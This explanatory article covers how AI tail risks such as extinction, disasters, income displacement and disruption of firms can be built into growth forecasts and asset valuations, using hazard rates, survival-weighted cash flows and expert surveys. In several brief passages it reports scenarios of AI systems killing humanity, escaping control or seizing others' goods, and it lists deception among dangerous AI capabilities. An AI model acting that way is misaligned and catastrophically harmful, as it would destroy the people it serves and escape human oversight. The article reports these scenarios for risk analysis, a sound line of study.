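# AI catastrophe and disruption risks in growth models and asset valuation

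## Growth, discounting and the kinds of AI tail risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make economies grow faster than they ever have, and it could also do damage on a scale that ordinary forecasts leave out. Economists call an outcome a tail risk when it is unlikely and its effect would be far larger than usual. For AI, the candidates include human extinction, disasters that people survive, a shift of income to the owners of AI, the failure of companies that AI makes obsolete and, on the favourable side, explosive growth. People who forecast living standards have to decide how to count such outcomes. Investors do too, because the price of a share or a bond depends on payments years or decades ahead, and some of these outcomes would stop the payments or send them to someone else. A few tools from economics and finance can be used for both forecasting and valuation.

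### Compound growth and present value

Anything that grows at a constant rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Wynne and Derr, reports that US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870. Its chart also sketches an AI boom and an extinction. At 1.9% a year, living standards double about every 37 years, and they have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1870. At 10% a year, which some observers think advanced AI could bring about, they would double in seven years and rise eighteenfold in 29.

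The present value of a future payment is the amount that would grow to equal it if invested today. If an investor can earn a rate r on other assets of similar risk, a payment of 1 due in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. At 8%, that is 0.45 for a payment due in ten years and 0.09 for one due in thirty. The discount rate r compensates the investor for both delay and risk. A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation discounts each payment an asset is expected to make and adds up the results.

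Take a claim that pays 1 a year, with payments that grow at 3% and a discount rate of 8%, and call it the standard claim. The payment at time t is worth e^(0.03t) × e^(−0.08t) = e^(−0.05t) today. The sum of all such payments, taken continuously and for ever, is 1/0.05 = 20. In general

V = cash flow / (r − g),

which is the constant-growth formula. (When payments come once a year, the cash flow in the formula is next year's, and the answer is again 20.)

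Payments in the first ten years contribute only 7.9 of the 20. By year ten the yearly payment has grown to 1.35, so the claim will then be worth 1.35/0.05 = 27, which is worth 12.1 today, or 61% of the total. Analysts call this piece the terminal value, the part of a valuation that comes from payments after the explicit forecast ends. Damodaran, in *Terminal Value*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, puts it at about 75% for a company with a five-year forecast and no period of extra growth. (For the standard claim, the share after year five is 78%.) Damodaran sees no flaw in this, since shareholders earn most of their return from rising prices anyway. But a catastrophe or a cheaper AI competitor in year eleven could take away the payments behind 61% of the price, even if every line of a ten-year forecast was correct.

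An 8% rate is realistic for shares. Damodaran estimated in *The Price of Risk* that US share prices at the start of 2026 implied an equity premium (the extra return over Treasury bonds) of 4.23%, while the bonds yielded about 4%. Those yields include expected inflation, so the 3% growth must too.

The result depends heavily on the gap between r and g. Raising growth from 3% to 4% increases V from 20 to 25. At 7% V is 100, and at 8% the sum has no finite value. Damodaran therefore caps perpetual growth at the growth rate of the economy, since a company that grew faster for ever would end up larger than the economy. AI puts this cap in doubt. If the whole economy grew at 10%, an analyst could not use that rate in the formula and leave r at 8%.

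### Expected value and risk aversion

The simplest summary of several possible futures is the expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. It can be a bad guide to what people will accept. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2007), in *Imputing Risk Tolerance from Survey Responses*, analysed a survey that offered Americans aged 51 to 61, and their spouses, a hypothetical new job with an even chance of doubling the family's income for life and an even chance of cutting it by a third. If current income is 1, expected income in the new job is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2/3 = 1.33, or a third more.

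Economists explain a refusal by the falling value of extra money. The usual formula is utility with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

An extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ is risk aversion. The higher γ is, the faster this value falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much with log utility (γ = 1) and a quarter as much with γ = 2.

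With log utility, the new job yields an expected utility of ½ log 2 + ½ log(2/3) = 0.14, compared with log 1 = 0 for keeping the old job, so the worker accepts. The gamble is as good as a certain raise of 15%. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, and the new job yields ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × (−1.5) = −1, the same as the utility of the old income. The worker is therefore indifferent, even though the new job's expected income is a third higher.

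Survey respondents were more cautious than that. Almost two-thirds of those questioned in 1992 refused even when the possible cut was only a fifth, which in this formula means γ above about 3.7. Some may have refused because they liked the job they had. When a 1998 version of the question made both jobs new, the share refusing fell to 57%, though later waves did not repeat the fall. The answers are also noisy. Nearly half of the 693 people who were asked the original question twice changed category. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they found a mean γ of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. Log utility (γ = 1) and γ = 2 therefore both have support, and the choice between them is disputed.

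The choice of γ matters most when the stakes are extreme. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. With γ = 2, raising consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, and raising it from 2 to infinity adds only another 0.5. A person with γ = 2 would therefore refuse a bet with an even chance of losing half their income, however large the finite prize, while a person with log utility would accept if winning more than doubled their income. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs growth from AI against the risk of extinction and finds that whether the risk is worth taking depends largely on this difference.

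With γ = 2, the utility formula gives a negative number at every income, so if death counts as zero, it ranks above life. Jones therefore adds a constant to utility, large enough to make life better than death. The size of the constant can be estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying, but not from their choices between gambles over income.

### Five tails

**Extinction** leaves no human to earn, own or consume anything. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, the economist and minister Andrew Leigh writes social welfare as

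W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where E stands for the expected value, ρ is time preference (the rate at which people discount wellbeing merely for coming later) and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 ever after. Extinction switches S_t off. In a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI system that has come to treat people as an obstacle kills almost all of them with engineered diseases in 2030. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) prices human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of an earlier $600 trillion estimate and the total wealth of the world. The figure is hard to defend. Over 8 billion people it comes to about $68,000 each, whereas Jones works with a US value of around $10 million per life, and wealth is in any case a price that living buyers pay.

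A **disaster** cuts consumption suddenly, but humanity survives. In Leigh's equation, c_t falls and S_t stays at 1. The lecture's historical cases include the Black Death, which killed around one in three Europeans, and COVID-19, which killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. An AI version would be a pandemic that terrorists design using language models and biological design tools, and that most people survive. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses the Great Depression to set the size of a loss-of-control scenario that brings decades of economic dislocation.

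**Displacement** moves income from most households to the owners of AI, though total output can rise at the same time. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), an asset-pricing paper that AI agents wrote to Chen's specification, models a breakthrough that raises total consumption by 50% and halves the typical household's share of it. That household then consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

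**Disruption** is a narrower risk, in which one company or industry loses its profits to AI-based competition. Fortune (2026) reported that software shares fell steeply in February 2026 because investors feared that large language models would replace what the companies sell. According to UBS, the price of software shares fell from 35 times forecast yearly earnings in 2025 to 26 times, although analysts' growth estimates stayed high. If these multiples equal 1/(r − g), under the simplifying assumption that companies pay out all their earnings, the drop is equivalent to a permanent fall in the growth rate g of about one percentage point, or a rise in the discount rate r of the same size.

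**Explosive growth** is the favourable tail. Jones examines growth of 10% a year, compared with about 2% historically in the US. Forty years of growth at 10% would multiply consumption by 55, compared with 2.2 at the usual rate. Hardly anyone loses except holders of fixed-payment assets, which fall in price if interest rates rise along with growth.

### Why one "AI risk premium" cannot cover them

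A risk premium is the extra return that investors require from an asset that pays poorly when they most need the money. The CRRA formula measures that need as the value of an extra unit of consumption. The table uses γ = 2 and sets this value at 1 today. For illustration, it assumes a disaster that cuts consumption by 25% and a ten-year boom in which everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year.

| Tail | Total output | Household consumption | Value of an extra unit to the household |
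|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | ends | none | nobody left to value it |
| Disaster | down 25% | down 25% | 1.8 |
| Displacement | up 50% | down 25% | 1.8 |
| Disruption of one company | little changed | little changed | about 1 |
| Explosive growth | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 0.14 |

Disaster and displacement hurt the household equally but push the price of AI shares in opposite directions. In a disaster, the shares probably fall along with everything else, so investors want a premium for holding them. In Chen's displacement case, AI companies' dividends jump while the household gets poorer, so the shares provide partial insurance and investors accept a lower return on them. Extinction risk weakens the motive to hold AI shares as insurance, because insurance pays out only if there are survivors. In the model, it also narrows the price gap between AI shares and other shares.

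Disruption hardly belongs in a risk premium. *Data Update 5 for 2026* (Damodaran, 2026) restates the basic result of portfolio theory that risks specific to one company average out across many holdings, while market-wide risks remain. A shareholder who owns both the software firm and its AI rival loses on one and gains on the other, so the threat should lower the software firm's expected cash flows and leave the discount rate r unchanged. (If the rival is a private company whose shares the public cannot buy, the loss starts to look like displacement.) A separate problem is that payments arriving in a boom are worth little, because they reach people who are already rich.

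Adding two percentage points to r for "AI risk" would cut the value of the standard claim from 20 to 14.3, whether it was a share in the threatened software firm or in the AI company threatening it. The resulting r of 10% would also be high by US standards, since Damodaran calculates that 80% of US companies have a cost of capital between 5.26% and 9.88%.

### Gains and losses in the same futures

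AI could raise growth within a few years, and national accounts would record the gains in money. The worst losses may come later, and much of what they would destroy, above all lives, has no market price. Discounting also gives less weight to anything far in the future. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that a 5% rate, applied to lives, makes one life today count for more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. Forecasters also can't estimate the gains and losses separately and subtract one from the other. Jones argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same futures in which it is powerful enough to transform living standards.

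A hypothetical example shows how the link between growth and extinction risk affects a forecast. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of changing nothing and a 20% chance of becoming very powerful. Very powerful AI has a 25% chance of causing extinction and otherwise triples consumption, so the overall chance of extinction is 5%. A forecaster who treats growth and extinction as independent would calculate an expected consumption multiple of (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) × 0.95 = 1.33. The correct multiple is 0.2 × 0.75 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.25, so about a quarter of the forecaster's expected gain comes from ignoring the link. Even the correct multiple counts extinction only as zero consumption and leaves out the value of the lives lost.

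## Probabilities of catastrophe and how to use uncertain ones

The 5% chance of extinction in that example is hypothetical, but it matches the median answer in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. Other estimates range from about 0.1% to near certainty. They also refer to different events and time periods, so a modeller has to convert them to a common yearly rate before comparing them or using them in a formula.

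### Where the numbers come from

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 replied, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers to the broadest question, on the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who got this version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%. When the question was limited to outcomes within 100 years, the median was also 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean as 14.4%. The means are about three times the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

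Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. To test this, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This partly answers the concern about bias, but it casts doubt on the 5% figure, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a very different figure from a self-selected group, with a mean of 50.5% on a similar question among people who came to a Harvard event on the subject.

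Forecasting tournaments use smaller groups and give them time to argue. Hadshar describes one from 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites roughly 3% as the tournament's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI this century, though Kauk notes that the superforecasters and the experts differed by about a factor of ten. The gap was wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

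The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. The estimated chance of a far smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is 62% by 2050.

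The threshold for catastrophe matters just as much in the study by Saeri and colleagues. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw one another's reasons along the way. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes new precautions. The mean was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. But the study counts anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

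*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports economic forecasts by 69 leading economists, as well as AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected US output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in the usual medium-run forecasts. We can't infer a value of h from these medians. Every respondent could believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still give 2.5% as a median, because the other 90% of the probability would be on outcomes without extinction.

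Personal estimates get the most attention. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A modeller can use this estimate because it specifies both an event and a time frame, which many others do not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

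Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' broadest question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models are probably repeating numbers that people had already published. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

### From a probability to a yearly hazard

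If the hazard h is constant, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT), and the chance P of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − e^(−hT). Solving for h gives

h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

A 10% chance within ten years is a hazard of 1.05% a year, and a 10% chance within a century is 0.105%. In an essay for investors, *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) compares Hubinger's estimate with an imaginary form of nuclear power that has a 10% chance of killing everyone over fifty years. The nuclear hazard is only 0.21% a year, although the two risks sound alike.

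Dividing P by T would do almost as well at these levels, but it fails at higher ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, gives an example with a 75% chance of losing control of AI during a rapid takeoff. It calculates that the hazards over the whole period must then add up to ln 4, or 1.39. Williams's 70% in three years implies a hazard of 40% a year, where simple division would give 23%.

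| Estimate | Event | Horizon | Sample | Median | Mean | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | about a quarter of 2,778 | 5% | 14.4% | 0.05% (median), 0.16% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | over 10% of people die within five years | to 2100 | – | 2% | – | 0.03% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | the same | to 2100 | – | 10% | – | 0.14% |
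| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | e.g. over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 5 years | 272 | – | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | extinction | 10 years | 1 person | above 10% | – | above 1.05% |

Only Hubinger's figure is strictly an estimate of h. The event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would usually leave most people alive, so it is a disaster with a yearly probability p. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 329 forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity. If both groups mean the same thing by catastrophe, the 10% in the rapid scenario implies a 3% chance of near-extinction, or about 0.04% a year. The researchers' survey combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might go on consuming, but they might own nothing, which could be as bad as extinction for a shareholder.

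The formula also assumes that the hazard never changes. A hazard of 1.05% a year, continued for a century, adds up to a 65% chance of extinction. Hubinger said nothing of the kind, and someone who expects all the danger to fall in the next decade would put the century's total at 10%. In the rapid scenario, the medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% afterwards. (A more realistic hazard would depend on how capable AI is and how far safety research has come.)

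### When the hazard itself is uncertain

Suppose an investor gives equal weight to two views: that AI cannot cause extinction, so h = 0, and that h = 2%. The expected hazard is 1% now. It falls as time passes, because survival is more likely if h = 0, and so each year survived is evidence for that view. After t years the weight on the 2% view is

w(t) = e^(−0.02t) / (1 + e^(−0.02t)),

and the expected hazard is 2% × w(t). That is 0.54% after fifty years of survival and 0.24% after a hundred.

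The standard claim stops paying when humanity ends, so the expected payment at time t shrinks by the factor e^(−ht), and the claim is worth 1/(r − g + h). Its value is 20 with h = 0 and 14.3 with h = 2%, for an average of 17.1. An investor who averaged the hazards first and treated the resulting 1% as certain would get 1/0.06 = 16.7.

The second method is wrong because it applies the same 1% to every year. Payments in the distant future arrive mostly if the first view is true, and under that view there is no hazard to discount for. Under the mixture, the chance that the claim is still paying after a hundred years is (1 + 0.14)/2 = 57%, compared with 37% under a known hazard of 1%. A constant hazard of 0.83% would give the correct value of 17.1. If humanity survives for fifty years, the claim will be worth 18.5 times its payment at that time, up from 17.1, even if nobody has made AI any safer.

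The gap between the two methods grows with the spread of the hazards. With equal weight on hazards of 0 and 10%, the average value is 13.3, whereas a known hazard of 5% gives 10. The gap hardly matters when the hazards are small. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, which correspond to about 0.3% and 0.0016% a year over 75 years. If the catastrophe ends all payments, the standard claim is worth 18.9 to the concerned camp and 20.0 to the sceptics, a difference of 6%, although their probabilities differ by a factor of more than 150.

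Analysts must also choose how to combine estimates from people who disagree. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, listed six members' estimates for AI as a possible precursor of existential risk: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. It combined them into 9.7% using a geometric mean, while their arithmetic mean is 17.3%. The difference can be far larger. For one set of historical comparisons, *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) got 6.69% from the arithmetic mean and 0.524% from the geometric mean. Very low estimates strongly affect the geometric mean, and a single zero makes it zero. The geometric mean makes sense if the forecasters are all making noisy estimates of the same quantity. If each estimate is a rival view that may turn out to be right, as with the two hazards above, expected values require the arithmetic mean.

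Surviving fifty years with weak AI would be little evidence of how dangerous the first year with a very powerful one will be, so an investor who expects AI to become that powerful shouldn't lower the hazard estimate on the schedule above.

### Whether such numbers belong in a model

Many people think that these probabilities are too weakly grounded to use at all. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The usual way to test a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, and nobody can do that with extinction. AI Impacts also discusses the worry that respondents with little practice in probabilities put down 5% for something they really regard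 as a one-in-a-million chance.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that two decades of serious discussion had not produced a single model of existential risk from AI. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* responds with a textbook market in which people trade the goods they own. One trader is a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. It would then own everything, so no trade could leave it better off, and killing everyone is always among its best choices. But the model assumes that the AI can do this, and it leaves out production, so people have no value to the AI as workers. The model gives the AI a motive but does not estimate how likely such a catastrophe is.

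Forecasters can partly make up for the lack of a track record by predicting smaller losses. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused harms of many sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand deaths. Their forecasts for around a billion deaths are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Anyone will be able to check the forecasts of smaller harms against what happens, but it is unknown whether skill at predicting those carries over to the largest ones.

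The standard reply to the objection is that leaving the number out is itself a guess. A valuation with no extinction term puts the standard claim at 20, the same as setting h = 0. AI Impacts argues similarly that any choice between hurrying a technology and regulating it already rests on a guess about the harm. This seems right, so zero needs a defence like any other value, but the argument doesn't support 1% over 0.01%. Leaving h out is also not always the same as setting it to zero, because an analyst who infers r from share prices, as Damodaran does with the equity premium, may already have included whatever hazard investors fear. Adding h would then count that hazard twice.

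### Deciding without a single number

The simplest alternative is to report a range. If disempowerment ends the payments too, the standard claim is worth 19.8 at the 100-year survey's median and 19.4 at its mean. It is worth 16.5 at a hazard of 1.05%, the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, and 2.2 at Williams's 40%. A range is easy to defend, but it doesn't settle whether an investor should buy.

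An investor who doesn't know the exact hazard h can calculate a break-even probability and judge only whether the risk is above or below it. If the claim costs 17, buying it is worthwhile when 1/(0.05 + h) is above 17, which means a hazard below 0.88% a year, or a chance of extinction below 8.4% within ten years. Hubinger's estimate is above this threshold and both figures from the researchers' survey are far below it, so the disagreement affects the decision at this price. At a price of 15, the threshold would be 1.67% a year, and an investor who took h to be 1.05% would also buy.

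Economists speak of ambiguity when people do not know the probabilities, and they have proposed several decision rules for it. With the same price of 17 and the same two possible hazards, 0 and 2%, an investor who gives the hazards equal weight values the claim at 17.1 and buys. Under the maxmin rule, the investor judges each option by its worst case, which for the claim is 14.3, and refuses. Under minimax regret, the investor chooses the option whose largest possible mistake is smaller. Buying could be a mistake of 2.7 (17 less 14.3) and refusing a mistake of 3 (20 less 17), so the investor buys. A milder rule, smooth ambiguity aversion, averages over the two views but penalises the spread between them. If the investor averages the logarithms of the two values, the claim is worth 16.9, slightly less than the price, so the investor refuses.

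These rules are most useful when people can agree on which hazards are possible, and they don't agree about AI. Maxmin depends entirely on the most pessimistic hazard the investor considers possible. If that is Williams's 40% a year, the worst-case value drops from 14.3 to 2.2, however unlikely the investor thinks that hazard is. Minimax regret then also rules out buying, because the largest possible regret from buying rises to 14.8, while the largest from refusing is still 3.

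## Valuing cash flows that a catastrophe could end

The formula 1/(r − g + h), which gave the values of 16.5 and 2.2 above, assumes that the hazard never changes and that a catastrophe stops every payment. Many people who worry about AI expect something else, such as ten dangerous years followed by safety, or a catastrophe that halves profits. The same method covers these cases because it simply multiplies each payment by the chance that someone will be there to receive it.

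### Weighting each payment by survival

For the standard claim, g is 3% and r is 8%. Here r has to be the return that investors would require if they were certain to survive. With the survival probability e^(−ht), the payment due at time t is worth

e^(gt) × e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(r − g + h)t)

today. Adding up all future payments gives

V = cash flow / (r − g + h).

A permanent catastrophe hazard of one percentage point lowers the value of the cash flows by as much as raising the discount rate or reducing growth by one point.

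If the danger ends after T years, the chance of survival falls to e^(−hT) and stays there. The value is then

V = (1 − e^(−(r − g + h)T)) / (r − g + h) + e^(−(r − g + h)T) / (r − g).

The first term is the value of payments during the dangerous years. The second is the terminal value, which investors receive only if humanity survives those years.

The lower limit of Hubinger's estimate, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, is equivalent to a hazard of 1.05% a year. At that hazard, the first ten years of payments are worth 7.5 instead of 7.9, and the terminal value falls by a tenth, from 12.1 to 10.9. The claim is therefore worth 18.4, or 8% less than the original 20. The loss is smaller than 10% because investors collect payments until extinction occurs. The claim would be worth 18.0 if the whole 10% risk were concentrated tomorrow, and 18.8 if it were concentrated at the end of year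 ten.

A catastrophe may also destroy only a fraction b of the payments. The easiest way to value this case is to split the claim in two. A share b of every payment stops at the catastrophe, and the remaining 1 − b continues whatever happens, so

V = b × (value if all payments stop) + (1 − b) × (value without any hazard).

This assumes that the catastrophe can happen only once. If it can recur with a yearly probability p, each time destroying the same fraction b of what is left, the expected payment in year t is multiplied by e^(−pbt), and V = cash flow / (r − g + pb).

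| Standard claim, 10% chance of catastrophe in the first ten years | Danger then ends | Same hazard for ever |
|---|---|---|
| All payments stop | 18.4 | 16.5 |
| Half of all later payments stop, once only | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| All payments stop, but growth is 1.05 points higher while the hazard lasts | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The middle row keeps r at 8%, which is doubtful. Shareholders who survive a catastrophe would be poorer, so they might demand a higher return on an asset that loses value in the same event.

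### How much growth offsets the hazard

The last row of the table follows from the exponents. If growth rises by x while the hazard is h, the expected payment is e^((g + x − h)t), so x and h cancel when they are equal. After ten years, 1.05 points of extra growth make the payment 11% larger, and investors have a 90% chance of receiving it. Since 1.11 × 0.9 ≈ 1, the expected payment is the same as it would be with neither the extra growth nor the hazard. This holds for every value of r, provided that r doesn't change.

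The rate r would probably change if the whole economy grew faster. If r also rose by 1.05 points during those ten years, the extra growth would add nothing and the claim would again be worth 18.4. The extra growth needed also depends on its timing. If it arrives only in the ten years after the danger, it has to be 1.7 points a year, because it comes too late to increase the early payments.

This kind of offset applies only to the price of the claim, because the formula treats extinction only as a loss of dividends. Most people would want much more than an 11% rise in income to accept a 10% chance of being killed.

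### Three ways to get it wrong

An analyst can count the risk twice by multiplying the payments by e^(−ht) and also adding h to r to allow for extinction. With a permanent hazard of 1.05%, this gives a value of 14.1 instead of 16.5. The mistake is harder to notice when r comes from market prices. Suppose investors fear extinction and have already lowered the claim's price to 16.5. An analyst who sees that price, and forecasts payments growing at 3% on the assumption that everyone survives, will infer a discount rate of 9.05%. That rate already includes the hazard, so it is right for forecasts that aren't weighted by survival. If the analyst also weights the payments by survival, the value again comes out at 14.1.

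For anyone who thinks the danger is temporary, applying one hazard to all years is a larger error. It more than doubles the loss, from 1.6 to 3.5, the same effect as permanently raising r by 1.05 points. A permanent addition of 0.43 points would give the correct value of 18.4, but only for this claim. If payments grew at 5% instead of 3%, the right addition would be 0.28 points, because more of the value would lie in the safe years after the danger. If the ten dangerous years begin five years from now, the claim is worth 18.8 instead of 18.4.

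The remaining error is to choose growth and hazard separately, although powerful AI may raise both. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI changes little, so g = 3% and h = 0. In the other, AI is powerful, so g = 5% and h = 2%. The claim is worth 1/0.05 = 20 in both futures, so its value today is 20. An analyst who treats growth and hazard as independent gives a quarter of the weight to fast growth without the hazard, where the claim is worth 33.3, and another quarter to the hazard without fast growth, where it is worth 14.3. The average over all four cases is 21.9, almost 10% too high, because it includes fast growth without the hazard, which happens in neither future.

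### Failure probabilities for young companies

Analysts already use a cruder version of the survival weight for companies that may run out of money. They value the company as if it will survive, then reduce that value by the probability of failure times the share of value that failure would destroy. If the chance of failure is 10% and half the value would be recovered, they deduct 5%.

A dispute over the valuation of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, shows how much that probability depends on judgment. As SpaceX prepared for its 2026 initial public offering (IPO, the first sale of shares to the public), *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (Damodaran, 2026) valued the business at $1.22 trillion and the shares at roughly $1.3 trillion, including cash from the offering. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, checked the spreadsheet and found the probability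 of failure set to zero. Damodaran had assigned Uber a 5% probability of failure before its IPO, Lyft, Airbnb and Zomato 10% each, and WeWork 20%. He gave Tesla 20% in June 2019, when debt threatened the company, and 10% in early 2020. He lowered it to zero only in November 2021, when Tesla was profitable and had more cash than debt due.

The complaint about consistency seems fair. SpaceX held slightly more cash than debt and expected to raise $75 billion, but Zomato also had plenty of cash and was still given a 10% probability of failure. SpaceX also lost about $5 billion in 2025 and depends on outside capital for its AI plans. But the choice of failure probability makes little difference to the decision. By capefearadvisors' calculation, each percentage point lowers the valuation by about $6.1 billion, so 10% would lower it by $61 billion. The offering price implied a value of about $1.8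 trillion, which Damodaran had already judged to be about $500 billion too high.

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would cost SpaceX's owners more than a 10% chance of failure, because they could recover half the value after a failure but nothing after extinction. More than four-fifths of the estimated value comes from payments after year ten, so weighting each payment by the chance of survival would lower the value by about 9%, or $110 billion. An analyst can include both risks, since they are different ways for payments to stop. If each has a 10% chance of occurring within ten years and they are independent, the company has an 81% chance of avoiding both.

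If a company loses money at first, the risk of a catastrophe can reduce its value by a larger percentage than the catastrophe's probability. Suppose a start-up's losses over the next ten years cost 3 in present value and its later profits are worth 15, so the company is worth 12. A 10% chance of extinction during those ten years cuts the later profits to 13.5 but the early losses only to about 2.9, because investors would pay most of them before any catastrophe. The start-up's value falls by 11%.

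Analysts can also value several complete scenarios and weight them by probability, as Morningstar did in *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued*. It used three scenarios for the company's AI business and valued the shares at $63, 53% below the offering price. Only the "moonshot" scenario, with orbital data centres and a rapidly reusable rocket, came near the offering price, so Morningstar (2026) concluded that buyers must consider the moonshot highly likely. Scenarios suit AI risk better than a single failure probability because an analyst can assign a higher hazard to the fast-growth scenario instead of treating growth and catastrophe risk as independent.

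Some finance scholars doubt that this arithmetic is worth doing for an AI company. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, argues that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics, and jokes that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably comes from assuming perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. For the standard claim, that half-point raises the value by 11%, from 20 to 22.2. This is less than the joke implies, but more than the 8% that ten years of Hubinger's minimum hazard would subtract. Extinction risk of that size is therefore well within the usual disagreement among analysts. Unlike ordinary forecasting errors, which can go in either direction, extinction risk can only lower the value, so leaving it out biases valuations upward.

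### What investors say about extinction

In September 2026, days after people inside Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, Peck asked several market professionals whether the warnings mattered to them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" and added that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings with investors. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus is on revenue. He also saw the danger as a reason for optimism about AI companies, because he said businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

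In the formula, Singh's argument means that g rises along with h. This is plausible for companies that sell AI, because they need only 1.05 percentage points of extra growth a year to offset a 10% risk over ten years. That is very little compared with the growth of Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. The argument doesn't extend to the rest of the stock market, because other companies face the same hazard and would be paying for the defences.

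Other investors Peck interviewed worried about losses from events they would survive. Paul Kedrosky said some fear that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, diluting the other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries far more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty update. His example matches the partial loss in the middle row of the table, but for a single company.

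None of these people gave a probability of extinction. Sarma could have given the same answer while believing that h is zero, that it is 1% and too small to discuss, or that an investor needn't care what it is.
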